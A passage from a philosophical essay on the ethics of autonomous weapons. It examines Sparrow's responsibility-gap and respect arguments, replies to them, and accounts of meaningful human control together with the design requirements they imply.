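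A machine that met this standard would be a moral person. Sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers' lives, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet the standard. One could dispute this theory of punishment, but doing so would change little, because the serious alternative to blaming nobody is to blame the commander.

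### Why choosing differs from missing

The obvious reply to Sparrow is that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Armies treat long-range artillery this way. An officer who orders a gun to fire knows that shells sometimes land off target, and is responsible for the people those stray shells kill. Sparrow agrees that the analogy may be close enough if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is unpredictable, and he places the autonomous weapons of 2007 in this category.

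Sparrow does not think the analogy holds for more sophisticated weapons. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they expect them to be more accurate, so autonomy cannot just be unpredictability, which would make more autonomous weapons less reliable. These weapons differ from others because they choose their own targets. The commander's orders influence that choice but do not determine it. Sparrow concludes that at some point it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible for any of the deaths that follow, including those of legitimate targets.

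Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a weapon "could" have attacked a different target remains "somewhat mysterious", and declines to settle the question of free will. This leaves a large gap in the argument. Suppose one artillery shell in a hundred lands on civilians, and an autonomous aircraft chooses to attack civilians on one mission in a hundred. A commander who knows both figures runs the same risk of hitting civilians with either order. Sparrow has to explain why the commander is responsible when the shell hits civilians but not when the aircraft does.

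The explanation must be that another decision comes between the order and the deaths. When a human subordinate decides to commit a massacre against orders, we shift most of the blame from the commander to the subordinate, but the subordinate is someone who can be blamed. If the aircraft cannot be blamed, one could just as well conclude that the commander is still to blame. Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that commanders can be responsible because they control the risk.

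### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, such as those who fought in Angola and Liberia, to show that someone can make decisions without being responsible for them. Children in combat decide whom to kill, but they do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. Their commanders do not control them, which Sparrow thinks makes it hard to hold the commanders responsible for what the children do.

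Sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, so unreliability is not the problem here. But the child might kill someone else, and Sparrow holds that anything able to act autonomously could do this.

Sparrow uses the comparison with child soldiers to describe agents that fall between tools and responsible adults. A shell only carries out the gunner's action, while an adult soldier acts independently and can take the blame. A child acts independently enough that the commander does not fully control the killing, but cannot take the blame for it. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to reach this intermediate stage as they become more complex, and finds it hard to imagine them advancing far enough to take the blame themselves.

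When child soldiers kill villagers, someone is probably to blame, and most people would blame the adult who armed the children. Sparrow replies that we tend to close the responsibility gap by stipulation, treating the child as if it were either a tool or an adult, and that this is not always convincing. Applying the stipulation to a weapon would sometimes mean punishing an officer for something the officer could not control. But it is not obviously unjust to punish an officer who knew what the weapon was like and could have chosen not to use it. Sparrow allows in another note that people can share responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions by helping it or creating the circumstances in which it acts.

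In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard denies that weapons can occupy Sparrow's middle region. He argues that either a weapon makes genuine moral decisions and is responsible for them, or the real decisions are those of the people who designed and deployed it. On this view, the responsibility gap appears only because critics credit the weapon with real decisions and then refuse to hold it responsible for them. Child soldiers show that an agent can decide without being fully responsible, but a child plainly has a mind, so Robillard can accept this about children without accepting it about weapons.

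Sparrow has since conceded some points. The 2016 paper says that the responsibility argument probably depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the paper itself uses, and that some planned weapons are likely to have no agency at all. In a 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, Sparrow finds it hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine that can tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor, and easier to see something wrong with an AI model like Claude choosing targets.

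Robillard's argument is persuasive for simple weapons. But attributing a weapon's behaviour to people does not guarantee that any of them deserves blame, because the programmers, testers and commander may each have acted reasonably.

### Does someone have to answer for every death?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject Sparrow's first premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They think the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and they compare its failures to those of other engineered products, such as bridges. Engineers design a bridge to an agreed tolerance, so if an extraordinary storm destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. That does not mean it was wrong to build the bridge. Likewise, an autonomous weapon might be permissible even if nobody is to blame for some of the deaths it causes, provided that its failure rate is low enough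 and the people exposed to the risk have no complaint of unfairness.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons need only distinguish civilians from combatants better than human soldiers do. Sparrow takes this as an argument that fewer deaths are always better, and he rejects it. He replies that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend this by saying that other soldiers kill three. We are entitled to expect soldiers to obey the rules perfectly, even though they seldom do. Simpson and Müller can accept this reply because, unlike Arkin, they tolerate only the failures that remain after everyone has taken proper care.

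Sparrow's aircraft is harder to fit into their account, because it bombs the soldiers on purpose and a bridge does nothing on purpose. But if Robillard is right, the aircraft's "purpose" is only the output of a calculation people wrote, and engineers can test how often that calculation goes wrong. The two objections are therefore stronger together.

A weapon with an acceptable failure rate can still distribute risk unfairly. Suppose human crews wrongly hit civilians in 3 of every 1,000 strikes, and an autonomous weapon does so in 1 of every 1,000. Over 1,000 strikes, the weapon reduces the expected number of wrongful hits from 3 to 1. But if the weapon is so cheap and so safe for its owners that they carry out 10,000 strikes, the expected number rises to 10. Sparrow worries that robotic weapons in general will make war more likely by removing the risk to one's own soldiers, so a regulator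 would have to consider how armies will use a weapon as well as how often it fails.

Simpson and Müller hold that there is a public responsibility to regulate how these weapons are designed and made. On their view, bereaved relatives get the rather bleak answer that the death fell within the agreed tolerance, but there is still someone to question about how that tolerance was set.

### Why human approval may not last

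Sparrow accepts that having a human approve each attack solves the problem of responsibility in the short to medium term. While writing the 2007 paper, Sparrow contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, an American programme to replace the army's main battle tank with a networked force in which many components could operate without a crew. The manager was quick to insist that a human would approve any use of lethal force, but Sparrow expected armies to abandon such assurances eventually.

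One reason to build weapons that work without human approval is the pace of combat, especially in the air, where humans may soon have too little time to decide. Enemies can also jam the links to an operator or attack the equipment those links rely on, and in 2016 Sparrow added that limited satellite capacity restricts how many remotely piloted aircraft an army can fly at once. A submarine that communicates regularly may reveal its position. Once one country has weapons that work without approval, its rivals will have a strong incentive to get them too.

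These are predictions about what armies will do, so they do not count against a weapon that actually waits for approval. They are better reasons to doubt that armies will keep to the rule without a treaty. Experience in Ukraine partly supports the claim about vulnerable links. Sparrow told Jacobin that an operator of some Ukrainian drones can designate a person or a tank, which the drone then chases when jamming prevents keeping a human in the loop. The operator still chooses the target, but jamming removes the operator from the last part of the attack.

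Even a human with the final say may depend on decisions made by software. Sparrow describes research on a display for fighter pilots in which a computer interprets radar and other data and uses icons to show the pilot what each object probably is, whether it is friendly, and how threatening it is. If the computer presents a friendly aircraft as an enemy and the pilot shoots it down, the pilot may not be to blame. This worry would remain even if pilots had no automation bias and trusted the display exactly as much as they should, because a pilot with seconds to act has no other way of making sense of the data.

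As a compromise, the weapon could refer only difficult cases to a human. The 2016 paper objects that recognising a morally difficult case takes the same kind of judgement as resolving it. If we could not trust a weapon to decide whether to attack a wounded soldier, we could not trust it to recognise that the question was difficult. This seems right about moral difficulty, but engineers could still program a weapon to refer a decision to a human in situations they specify beforehand, such as when it detects more people near a target than expected.

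### Respect between killer and killed

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow looks for an objection to autonomous weapons that would apply even if they were accurate. He concedes that they may become highly reliable at distinguishing military from civilian targets in restricted settings, such as submarine warfare, air combat, or attacks on tanks in a defined area. He also rejects the claim that they are inherently indiscriminate.

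Sparrow draws on Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), which tries to explain why some acts are wrong in war even when they would help to win it. Nagel holds that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". The person should be able to recognise the act as directed at them, rather than merely at a situation in which they are an obstacle. On this view, a soldier can shoot at an enemy soldier and still treat the enemy as a person, because the soldier is responding to the fact that the enemy is a combatant. Sparrow describes this way of relating to the enemy as an interpersonal relationship that must exist between the killer and the person killed.

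If an autonomous weapon decides whom to kill, the relationship of respect between attacker and target appears to be missing, however accurate the weapon is. The weapon cannot regard anyone as a person, and no human being has decided that this particular target should die.

But Sparrow recognises that this argument depends on treating the weapon as the killer. If it is only a tool, the relationship is between the officer who launched it and the people it kills, and not knowing who they are does not rule out respecting them. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who is there either. When a soldier lays a mine, it is not even settled who the victim will be. If respect is possible with these weapons, it is hard to see why it would be impossible with an autonomous one.

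Sparrow notes that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines. It is also somewhat inconsistent to praise a weapon for making complex decisions by itself and then call it a mere tool when someone asks who did the killing. Still, Sparrow accepts that at least some autonomous weapons should probably count as tools, and the strong form of the Nagelian argument does not apply to them.

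### Disrespect by convention

Sparrow's fallback argument is that using an autonomous weapon may express disrespect even if the weapon is only a tool. What counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared social understandings. Mutilating an enemy's corpse, for example, is a war crime because of what it expresses, even though the dead person doesn't suffer. Which acts count as mutilation can vary between societies and over time, but the duty to treat the dead with respect remains. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar contempt, and cites a 2013 American survey that found strong public hostility to the idea.

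Defenders of these weapons point out that a missile kills its victim in the same way whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft or a crewed helicopter. Sparrow answers that an officer who sends an autonomous aircraft kills by means of the whole system, including the part that selects the target, rather than by firing the missile, and that people find this means of killing disrespectful.

The survey is weak support for such an important step. People may dislike the idea of killer robots because they expect them to malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, and neither worry is about respect for enemy soldiers. Sparrow calls disrespect the most plausible interpretation, but the paper does not rule out the others.

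A convention can also disappear. Sparrow acknowledges in a note that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to autonomous weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines, and the objection would then lapse. Oddly, this means armies could make the weapons acceptable by using them often enough. Sparrow hopes instead that a treaty will establish these weapons as evil in themselves, as has happened with chemical weapons, and that people will come to think this was true all along.

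Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) that there is no real difference between the attitudes conveyed by autonomous weapons and by widely accepted ones, so respect cannot justify treating them differently. Sparrow's own comparison with cruise missiles supports their argument. Their objection is less decisive against the argument from convention, because conventions can attach great importance to otherwise trivial differences. It would succeed if people's hostility to autonomous weapons depended on a mistaken belief that they are different in kind, and faded once people saw the mistake.

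Jenkins and Purves also consider a case where an army could permissibly send soldiers but would expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons. They suggest that sending the weapons would then be consistent with respect. This case is difficult for Sparrow, because sparing the enemy's soldiers an indignity would mean more civilian deaths. Sparrow discusses a related claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. He regards such consent as practically coerced, since the civilians can only choose between two ways of being put in danger. That is a fair reason not to rely on their consent, but it does not show that the more dangerous option respects them more.

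Sparrow revisits the topic in a later essay for the same journal, *Robots and Respect Revisited*, which, according to its subtitle, moves from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. The essay appears to belong to a series that Ethics & International Affairs (2026) commissioned for its fortieth volume, in which contributors revisit their highly cited articles. The wider subject matters for any account based on individual weapons, because each missile in an operation could be a simple tool with an assigned target while software chose the targets and the order of attack.

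### What soldiers have agreed to

Jenkins and Purves later drew their own distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. With Michael Skerker, they argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and the moral equality of combatants* (2020) that soldiers who join up enter a "martial contract", in which they give up their right not to be attacked, but only with respect to other human beings. A machine cannot understand the value of a human life, so it does not acquire the permission to kill that an enemy soldier has, and the enemy soldier cannot transfer that permission to it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to kill soldiers therefore breaks the contract and disrespects them.

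This is more specific than Sparrow's argument. Without relying on an opinion poll, it explains why soldiers, who may lawfully be killed, could still complain about being killed by a robot. It also explains why a remotely piloted drone is different, however far away its pilot is.

It is hard to know what the contract permits. Few soldiers have considered whether they were waiving their rights only towards humans, so the restriction has to come from what it would be reasonable for them to accept. If both sides used autonomous weapons and every recruit knew it, an army could argue that its enemies had accepted the risk, much as they accept the risk of artillery. Skerker and colleagues also assume that the machine does the targeting. If the weapon is a tool, the commander is using the permission rather than transferring it, and their argument has the same problem as the Nagelian one.

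### Two designs

Sparrow does not say how to build an acceptable weapon. The designs below are derived from the two conditions, and they differ considerably.

For a human to be responsible for its attacks, the weapon should be a tool that carries out a human's choice of target. It should not have general goals, such as lowering enemy morale, that it can pursue by means nobody anticipated. A fixed instruction to attack only what matches a narrow target profile leaves much less room for the kind of decision the aircraft made in Sparrow's example. The weapon also should not learn in the field, because the army would then be using something different from what it tested.

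A neural network that engineers train in advance and then freeze is a borderline case. The 2007 argument about programmers applies less clearly because the network does not learn in battle. But the 2016 paper defines an autonomous weapon partly by the uncertainty that remains about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. The paper gives machine learning as a prime example of a cause of this uncertainty. Engineers could try to reduce it by testing the network until they know how often it fails and in what conditions. The commander would need to see the results before choosing to use the weapon.

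It is less clear how precisely the human must choose the target. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), operators programmed the drone to fly to the area, but its onboard AI reportedly selected the specific object to attack. Sparrow told Jacobin that it was not clear that the drone was fully autonomous, because humans had chosen the petrol station and decided that the drone would attack gas cylinders. If so, the responsibility condition allows a weapon to do some searching, provided that a person has chosen the kind of target and the place, since it is certainly not hard to say who should answer for this attack.

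Sparrow's account does not require a data link, because a cruise missile that nobody can recall is acceptable if an officer chose its target and can answer for the choice. The design must, however, record who authorised the attack and why, since Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know both. As on the attack-by-attack account, an officer who relies on software to choose the target needs independent information.

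The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* holds that humans who act on the output of a decision aid still respect the people affected. Sparrow's fighter pilot example suggests that responsibility is harder to preserve this way than respect.

The respect condition may leave engineers with little to do except keep people out of the target profile, because if it is contemptuous to send a machine to kill a person, better sensors will not make it less so. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which would impose a similar limit.

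Sparrow argues in a 2016 paper that there is something ethically problematic about autonomous attacks even in the restricted settings where they would be most accurate, such as attacks on tanks and ships. Like many military objects, these have people inside them. Yet Sparrow is hardly troubled by anti-tank mines, which also kill crews. Perhaps the public tolerates a machine that destroys a vehicle with soldiers in it but not one that hunts soldiers on foot. In that case, the limits on the design depend on public attitudes, which could change while the weapon is in service.

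A weapon that attacks crewed vehicles would also have to recognise when the crew had stopped fighting. Sparrow considers "surrender beacons", which forces could carry to signal that they had given up, and thinks they might be more feasible for vehicles and ships than for individual soldiers. But a ship whose guns have been destroyed, and whose crew is fully occupied keeping it afloat, may look the same on radar as one ready to fight. A designer could avoid these problems by restricting the weapon to targets with nobody on board, such as incoming missiles and uncrewed drones.

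## Weapons that respond to human moral reasons

Sparrow suspects that a commander loses control once a weapon chooses its own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, think people can stay in control of a machine that makes such choices. They base their account on a theory of free will and derive requirements for designers from it.

### Guidance control and regulative control

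The theory comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in a 1998 book that responsibility depends on control and distinguished two kinds, regulative control and guidance control. Their summary of the book, *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000), describes regulative control as a "dual power" to perform an action and to do otherwise. Guidance control does not require the ability to do otherwise.

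A common illustration is a learner driver who turns right in a car with dual controls. If the learner had tried to go left, the instructor would have forced the car right, but the instructor never has to touch the wheel. Because the car would have gone right either way, the learner lacks regulative control over its direction. But the learner does steer the car, for their own reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires this kind of control.

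Guidance control requires that the mechanism leading to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, be moderately responsive to reasons. Such a mechanism would, in a wide enough range of circumstances, lead the person to recognise a strong reason and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so a decision driven by the phobia fails this test.

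The mechanism must also be the person's own. People take ownership of it by seeing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for those effects. Anyone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. A victim of brainwashing does not meet this condition, even if they respond to reasons very well, because the reasons are somebody else's.

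Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, so they think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. A compatibilist can therefore ask whether a machine is connected to people in the right way for them to remain responsible for a decision they hand to it. If responsibility required a special human power to escape causation, handing over the decision might automatically end their responsibility.

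### From a person to a weapon system

Some philosophers argue that the tools people think with are part of their minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply a similar idea to action. They treat the weapon, operators, interfaces and software as parts of the mechanism by which a commander acts, so the conditions for guidance control apply to the whole system of people and machines.

To explain how such a system could respond to reasons, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires a belief to vary with the facts. Suppose you watch Roger Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer then wins the real match too. Your belief is true and reasonable, but it is not knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he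 had lost.

A system that tells an officer whether there are children at a target has to meet a similar standard:

1. If there were no children, the system would not report any.
2. If there were children, the system would report them.

A good record does not establish either of these. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learns to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and gets every new picture right. It does so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Software that works with probabilities can still meet the standard, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

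Following the facts is only half of what they require, because the system must also act on people's moral reasons. They state two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking of reasons.** The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the effects.
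- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately judge them for those effects because of their role.

### Whose reasons count

The reasons must be human, but they need not be the operator's. A weapon may be under control if it sufficiently follows the reasons of its designers, legislators or policy-makers. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that nobody can settle in advance whose reasons matter, because this depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. They also say that the machine only has to respond to the reasons relevant to its task, without any general capacity for moral understanding. Those reasons would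 be few for a gun that fires only at missiles over open sea.

The reasons a weapon responds to don't have to be good. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon meets both conditions, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable.

The word "reason" here can mean whatever moves a person to act, or a fact that counts for or against acting. A commander who mistakes a school for a barracks may be moved to bomb it, although the children inside are a strong reason not to. The theory of guidance control seems to need the second meaning. Addicts respond very reliably to their cravings, and lack control because they fail to respond to the good reasons for giving up. But a weapon that responded to good reasons would sometimes have to disobey its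 commander.

### What the traced person must understand

Tracing is familiar from cases of drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to be responsible at the moment of a crash, but we trace the responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink. Van den Hoven applies this idea to pilots who rely on collision-avoidance systems. A pilot should check before the flight whether the system will allow the right action in an emergency, and a pilot who fails to check may be responsible for a later collision. Since pilots depend on engineers and inspectors, designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

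Understanding a machine also includes knowing its quirks. In another footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The old crew knows this and reads the gauge correctly, but a new crew that hasn't been told will be misled. Meaningful human control over a weapon could therefore be lost when it passes to a new unit.

Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to check before using an autonomous weapon: its range, accuracy and explosive power, whether civilians may be present, and whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place. The general must also ask whether the mission needs closer supervision, whether staff could deactivate the weapon immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. Santoni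 de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it. They also worry that people who depend on computers for decisions feel less responsible for the results.

### How each condition can fail

A hypothetical drone finds tanks by the heat and noise of their engines and cannot tell a tank from a large tractor. An officer has studied the test results and accepts that people will rightly blame whoever launches the drone if it kills a farmer. The officer wants to spare farmers and expects none to be out at night, but one is out on a tractor, and the drone attacks it. This case satisfies tracing, because the officer understood both the drone and the responsibility for launching it. It fails tracking of reasons, because the officer's reason to spare the farmer made no difference to what the drone did.

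If an officer who does not care about farmers used the same drone, it would be under control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reasoning about the unlawful attack, since it does everything this officer wants. The callous officer would have control and the conscientious one would not, even though the drone behaves identically. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could avoid this result by letting the law of war determine which reasons are relevant, whoever launches the weapon, but then the unlawful attack would no longer be an example of control. Giving up the example would probably be better, since tracing alone explains why the commander is culpable.

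Tracing can also fail by itself. Suppose engineers improve the drone until it reliably spares tractors and breaks off its attack when a tank crew surrenders. The programmers know the conditions in which it would still make mistakes, but they consider the commanders responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but think the drone works everywhere. The drone has responded to the right reasons on every mission so far, but nobody both knows its limits and expects to be held responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this division of knowledge creates a responsibility gap. They want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards.

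### Why the weapons of 2018 failed

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue on two grounds that autonomous weapons fail to track human moral reasons. First, the weapons are unlikely to follow the reasons of the military personnel behind them, and in particular cannot follow the reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality that international law requires. Second, they are too inflexible to adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield. A machine that could distinguish civilians from combatants would still have to recognise civilians who only appear to be taking part in armed resistance.

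The conclusion applies only to robots that start attacks without human supervision in unstructured environments. It leaves open the possibility that some defensive systems could be both fully autonomous and under control. It is also about the robots of 2018. AI has advanced enormously since then, so anyone who repeats the conclusion today needs evidence about current machines.

High accuracy in a test would not be enough. Suppose testers have 1,000 photographs, half of tanks and half of tractors. Of the 500 tanks, 475 are on mud and 25 are on grass. Of the 500 tractors, 25 are on mud and 475 are on grass. A classifier that ignores the vehicle and calls anything on mud a tank gets the 475 tanks on mud and the 475 tractors on grass right, which is 95% of the photographs. A weapon that relied on it would attack every tractor on mud. A better test would show the classifier the same tractor on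 both surfaces and check whether its answer changes.

Testers could examine legal judgements in a similar way by changing one relevant fact at a time. A soldier's hands could be on a rifle in one version of a scene and raised in surrender in the next. To test proportionality, testers could vary the number of civilians near a target while keeping its military value the same. There would be no single correct answer, because the law doesn't specify how much harm to civilians a given military advantage can justify. Testers could still check whether the machine becomes less likely to attack as the number of civilians rises, and whether its decisions stay within the range that experienced commanders would accept. A language model that correctly answered written questions about targeting law would pass only part of this test, because a weapon has to get the facts from its sensors.

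The legal scholar Mark Roorda proposes a way around the machine's limitations. If commanders follow procedures such as NATO's, they will use autonomous weapons only where those weapons behave as intended, and otherwise they will be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller can be far away and act well in advance, but they object that existing procedures do not guarantee that any commander really understands the weapon. This objection is a reason to improve training and procedures, but it does not show that Roorda's approach could never work.

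### Near and distant reasons

A system often has to respond to several reasons at once, and they can conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to steer right is near, the plan to get home safely is more distant, and a society's laws and values are more distant still. Distant reasons are usually more complex and affect the system's behaviour through nearer ones.

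Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car also failed to detect that the driver was not going to step in, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. It responded to near reasons, since it would have slowed down if the driver had braked, but not to the driver's more distant wish to arrive alive. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control.

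They offer a simple algorithm with two rules:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that the first rule allows.

In one of their stories, a tired driver reaches the scene of an accident and tries to drive past. The car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells the driver to get out and help, because a legal duty to rescue people outranks the driver's plan to go home.

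The same rules could apply to a weapon, although Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not discuss one. The operator's command to fire at a particular vehicle would be a near reason. The commander's plan to stop an armoured column would be more distant, and the legal protection of the wounded would be more distant still. If the vehicle turned out to be an ambulance, the weapon would not fire, even on the operator's command.

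However, a reason's distance is a poor guide to its moral importance. A general's plan to win quickly, whatever the harm, is more distant than a pilot's reluctance to bomb a particular house with children in it, so the algorithm would follow the plan unless a still more distant law forbade the attack. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that other algorithms could give priority to nearer reasons, and that people may reasonably disagree about which reasons a system should follow. The scale helps designers list possible conflicts, but they need another basis for resolving them.

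A practical objection is that machines may be unable to recognise reasons and conflicts between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the whole system, including the people in it, has to respond to reasons. Good design can also provide much of this responsiveness. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists can have its own lane, and an army could likewise keep a weapon away from places where difficult moral choices would arise.

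### Four properties and the weapon features they imply

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. They consider each property necessary for control but do not think all four together guarantee it. They developed the list by brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrate it with self-driving cars and hiring software. The weapon features below derive from these properties.

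#### A morally bounded operating domain

Carmakers specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify where a system ought to operate. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but that is not what it ought to be used for.

They suggest enforcing the physical part of this boundary with geofencing, which keeps a machine inside a set area, and envelope protection, which stops a pilot from giving commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits. An autonomous weapon could stay unarmed outside an approved area, or hold its fire when it detects more people near a target than its commander expected. Moral boundaries are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not the machine, to decide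 when to depart from them.

#### Shared representations

People and machines need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings, and each other's abilities. If a driver expects the car to steer while its software leaves steering to the driver, nobody steers. A weapon's display should therefore show continuously whether the weapon may fire by itself or needs an order. It should also show how the weapon has classified an object, on what evidence, and in which conditions its classifications tend to be wrong.

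The software also needs a suitable representation of the commander's aims. A commander who orders an attack on "tanks" probably does not mean burnt-out wrecks or a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands. Designers would have to agree on what such orders mean with the people who will use the weapon, and then test whether the software applies those meanings.

#### Authority matched to responsibility

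Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human–machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. For example, a car that warns its driver at the last second leaves the driver with the authority to steer but not the ability to avoid a crash.

An army that holds an operator responsible for each strike must therefore give the operator the information, time and means to abort it, as the attack-by-attack account also requires. Engineers could measure how long trained operators take to recognise a mistake, then make the weapon wait at least that long. Where this is impossible, responsibility should move to the commander who decided to use the weapon, provided the commander had the ability and authority to make that decision properly.

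#### Links from the machine's acts to aware humans

The last property requires that whoever makes a morally important decision about a system be aware of their responsibility at the time, and that investigators be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which did not explicitly require a record.

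An army could keep a log of who approved the target profile, who tested the software, who launched the weapon and what they knew about its faults. Since a loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, the log has to stay at the launch site, and the weapon would have to transmit its final sensor data before impact. The transmission could reveal the weapon's position, and jamming could block it. A log also cannot make people aware of their responsibility. An officer can sign a page of warnings without reading it, so that awareness depends on training and on giving people time to think.

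Work on these ideas continues mostly outside the military. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) applies them to cars.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood argues that tracking reasons is not necessary for control. If you set your office thermostat to 72°F, you control the temperature, although the thermostat doesn't respond to moral reasons. If a colleague who becomes ill in cold rooms is coming to visit, you have a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat will still keep the room at 72°F.

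Because a thermostat may seem too simple to compare with an autonomous weapon, Wood imagines a smarter one. It uses machine learning to estimate how warm you feel and adjusts the room to suit you. You can change its settings only in the early morning. On the day your colleague visits, you wear a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and your colleague suffers. Wood says that the thermostat was under your control throughout and that you simply forgot your obligations. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons, because it does not treat them as decision-makers.

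Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's point about whole systems answers the simple thermostat example well, because you are part of the heating system and can turn the dial when your colleague arrives. The legal criticism is also partly mistaken, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a machine to have moral understanding. But they invite it by complaining that autonomous weapons "cannot track the reasoning required by international law".

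The locked thermostat example is harder to answer. Once the morning has passed, neither you nor the thermostat can respond to your colleague's needs. Defenders of the account can say that you are responsible for the cold room but no longer control it, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. Wood would say that you had control and used it badly. The defenders' description seems better when more is at stake, because few people would think a hospital had adequate control of a ward's heating if no one could change it until the next morning.

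### Wood's bullets

Wood's other example is a person who fires blindly into the air. This person doesn't control exactly where each bullet lands, but clearly controls the gun and is using it negligently and criminally. Wood argues that if this person lacks meaningful control, so does anyone whose bullet is blown off course by the wind, which would make meaningful control depend on the weather.

The argument about wind is unconvincing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask only for a reasonable threshold of reliability. A trained marksman can allow for a breeze or decide not to fire in a gale, so where the bullets go still depends largely on the marksman's reasons. When someone fires blindly, nobody's reasons for sparing the people below affect where the bullets land. We would naturally say that this shooter controls the gun but not who gets hit. Wood also distinguishes control of a weapon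 from control of outcomes, so the disagreement is partly about which of these meaningful human control should cover.

The example poses a problem, however, because it suggests that responsibility does not require tracking of reasons. The shooter understands what guns do and is fully to blame for any deaths, so tracing is satisfied and responsibility is clear even though tracking fails. Tracking may be useful mainly for preventing wrongful deaths. Himmelreich avoids the problem by defining control in terms of a commander's orders, without requiring the weapon to respond to moral reasons.

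### A weapon that no one can stop

Guidance control does not require the ability to do otherwise, which raises the worry that a weapon could respond to moral reasons even though no one could stop it. The car that forces its driver to help at an accident is an example, because it responds to society's reasons and the driver cannot overrule it.

Fischer and Ravizza's own work suggests that the ability to intervene matters when the question is what someone failed to do. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to help. Unknown to him, the child will drown within a second, so he could not have saved the child. He may be responsible for deciding not to try, but there is reason to say that he is not responsible for failing to save the child. Likewise, an officer who cannot recall a weapon may be responsible for launching it without being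 responsible for failing to stop it later.

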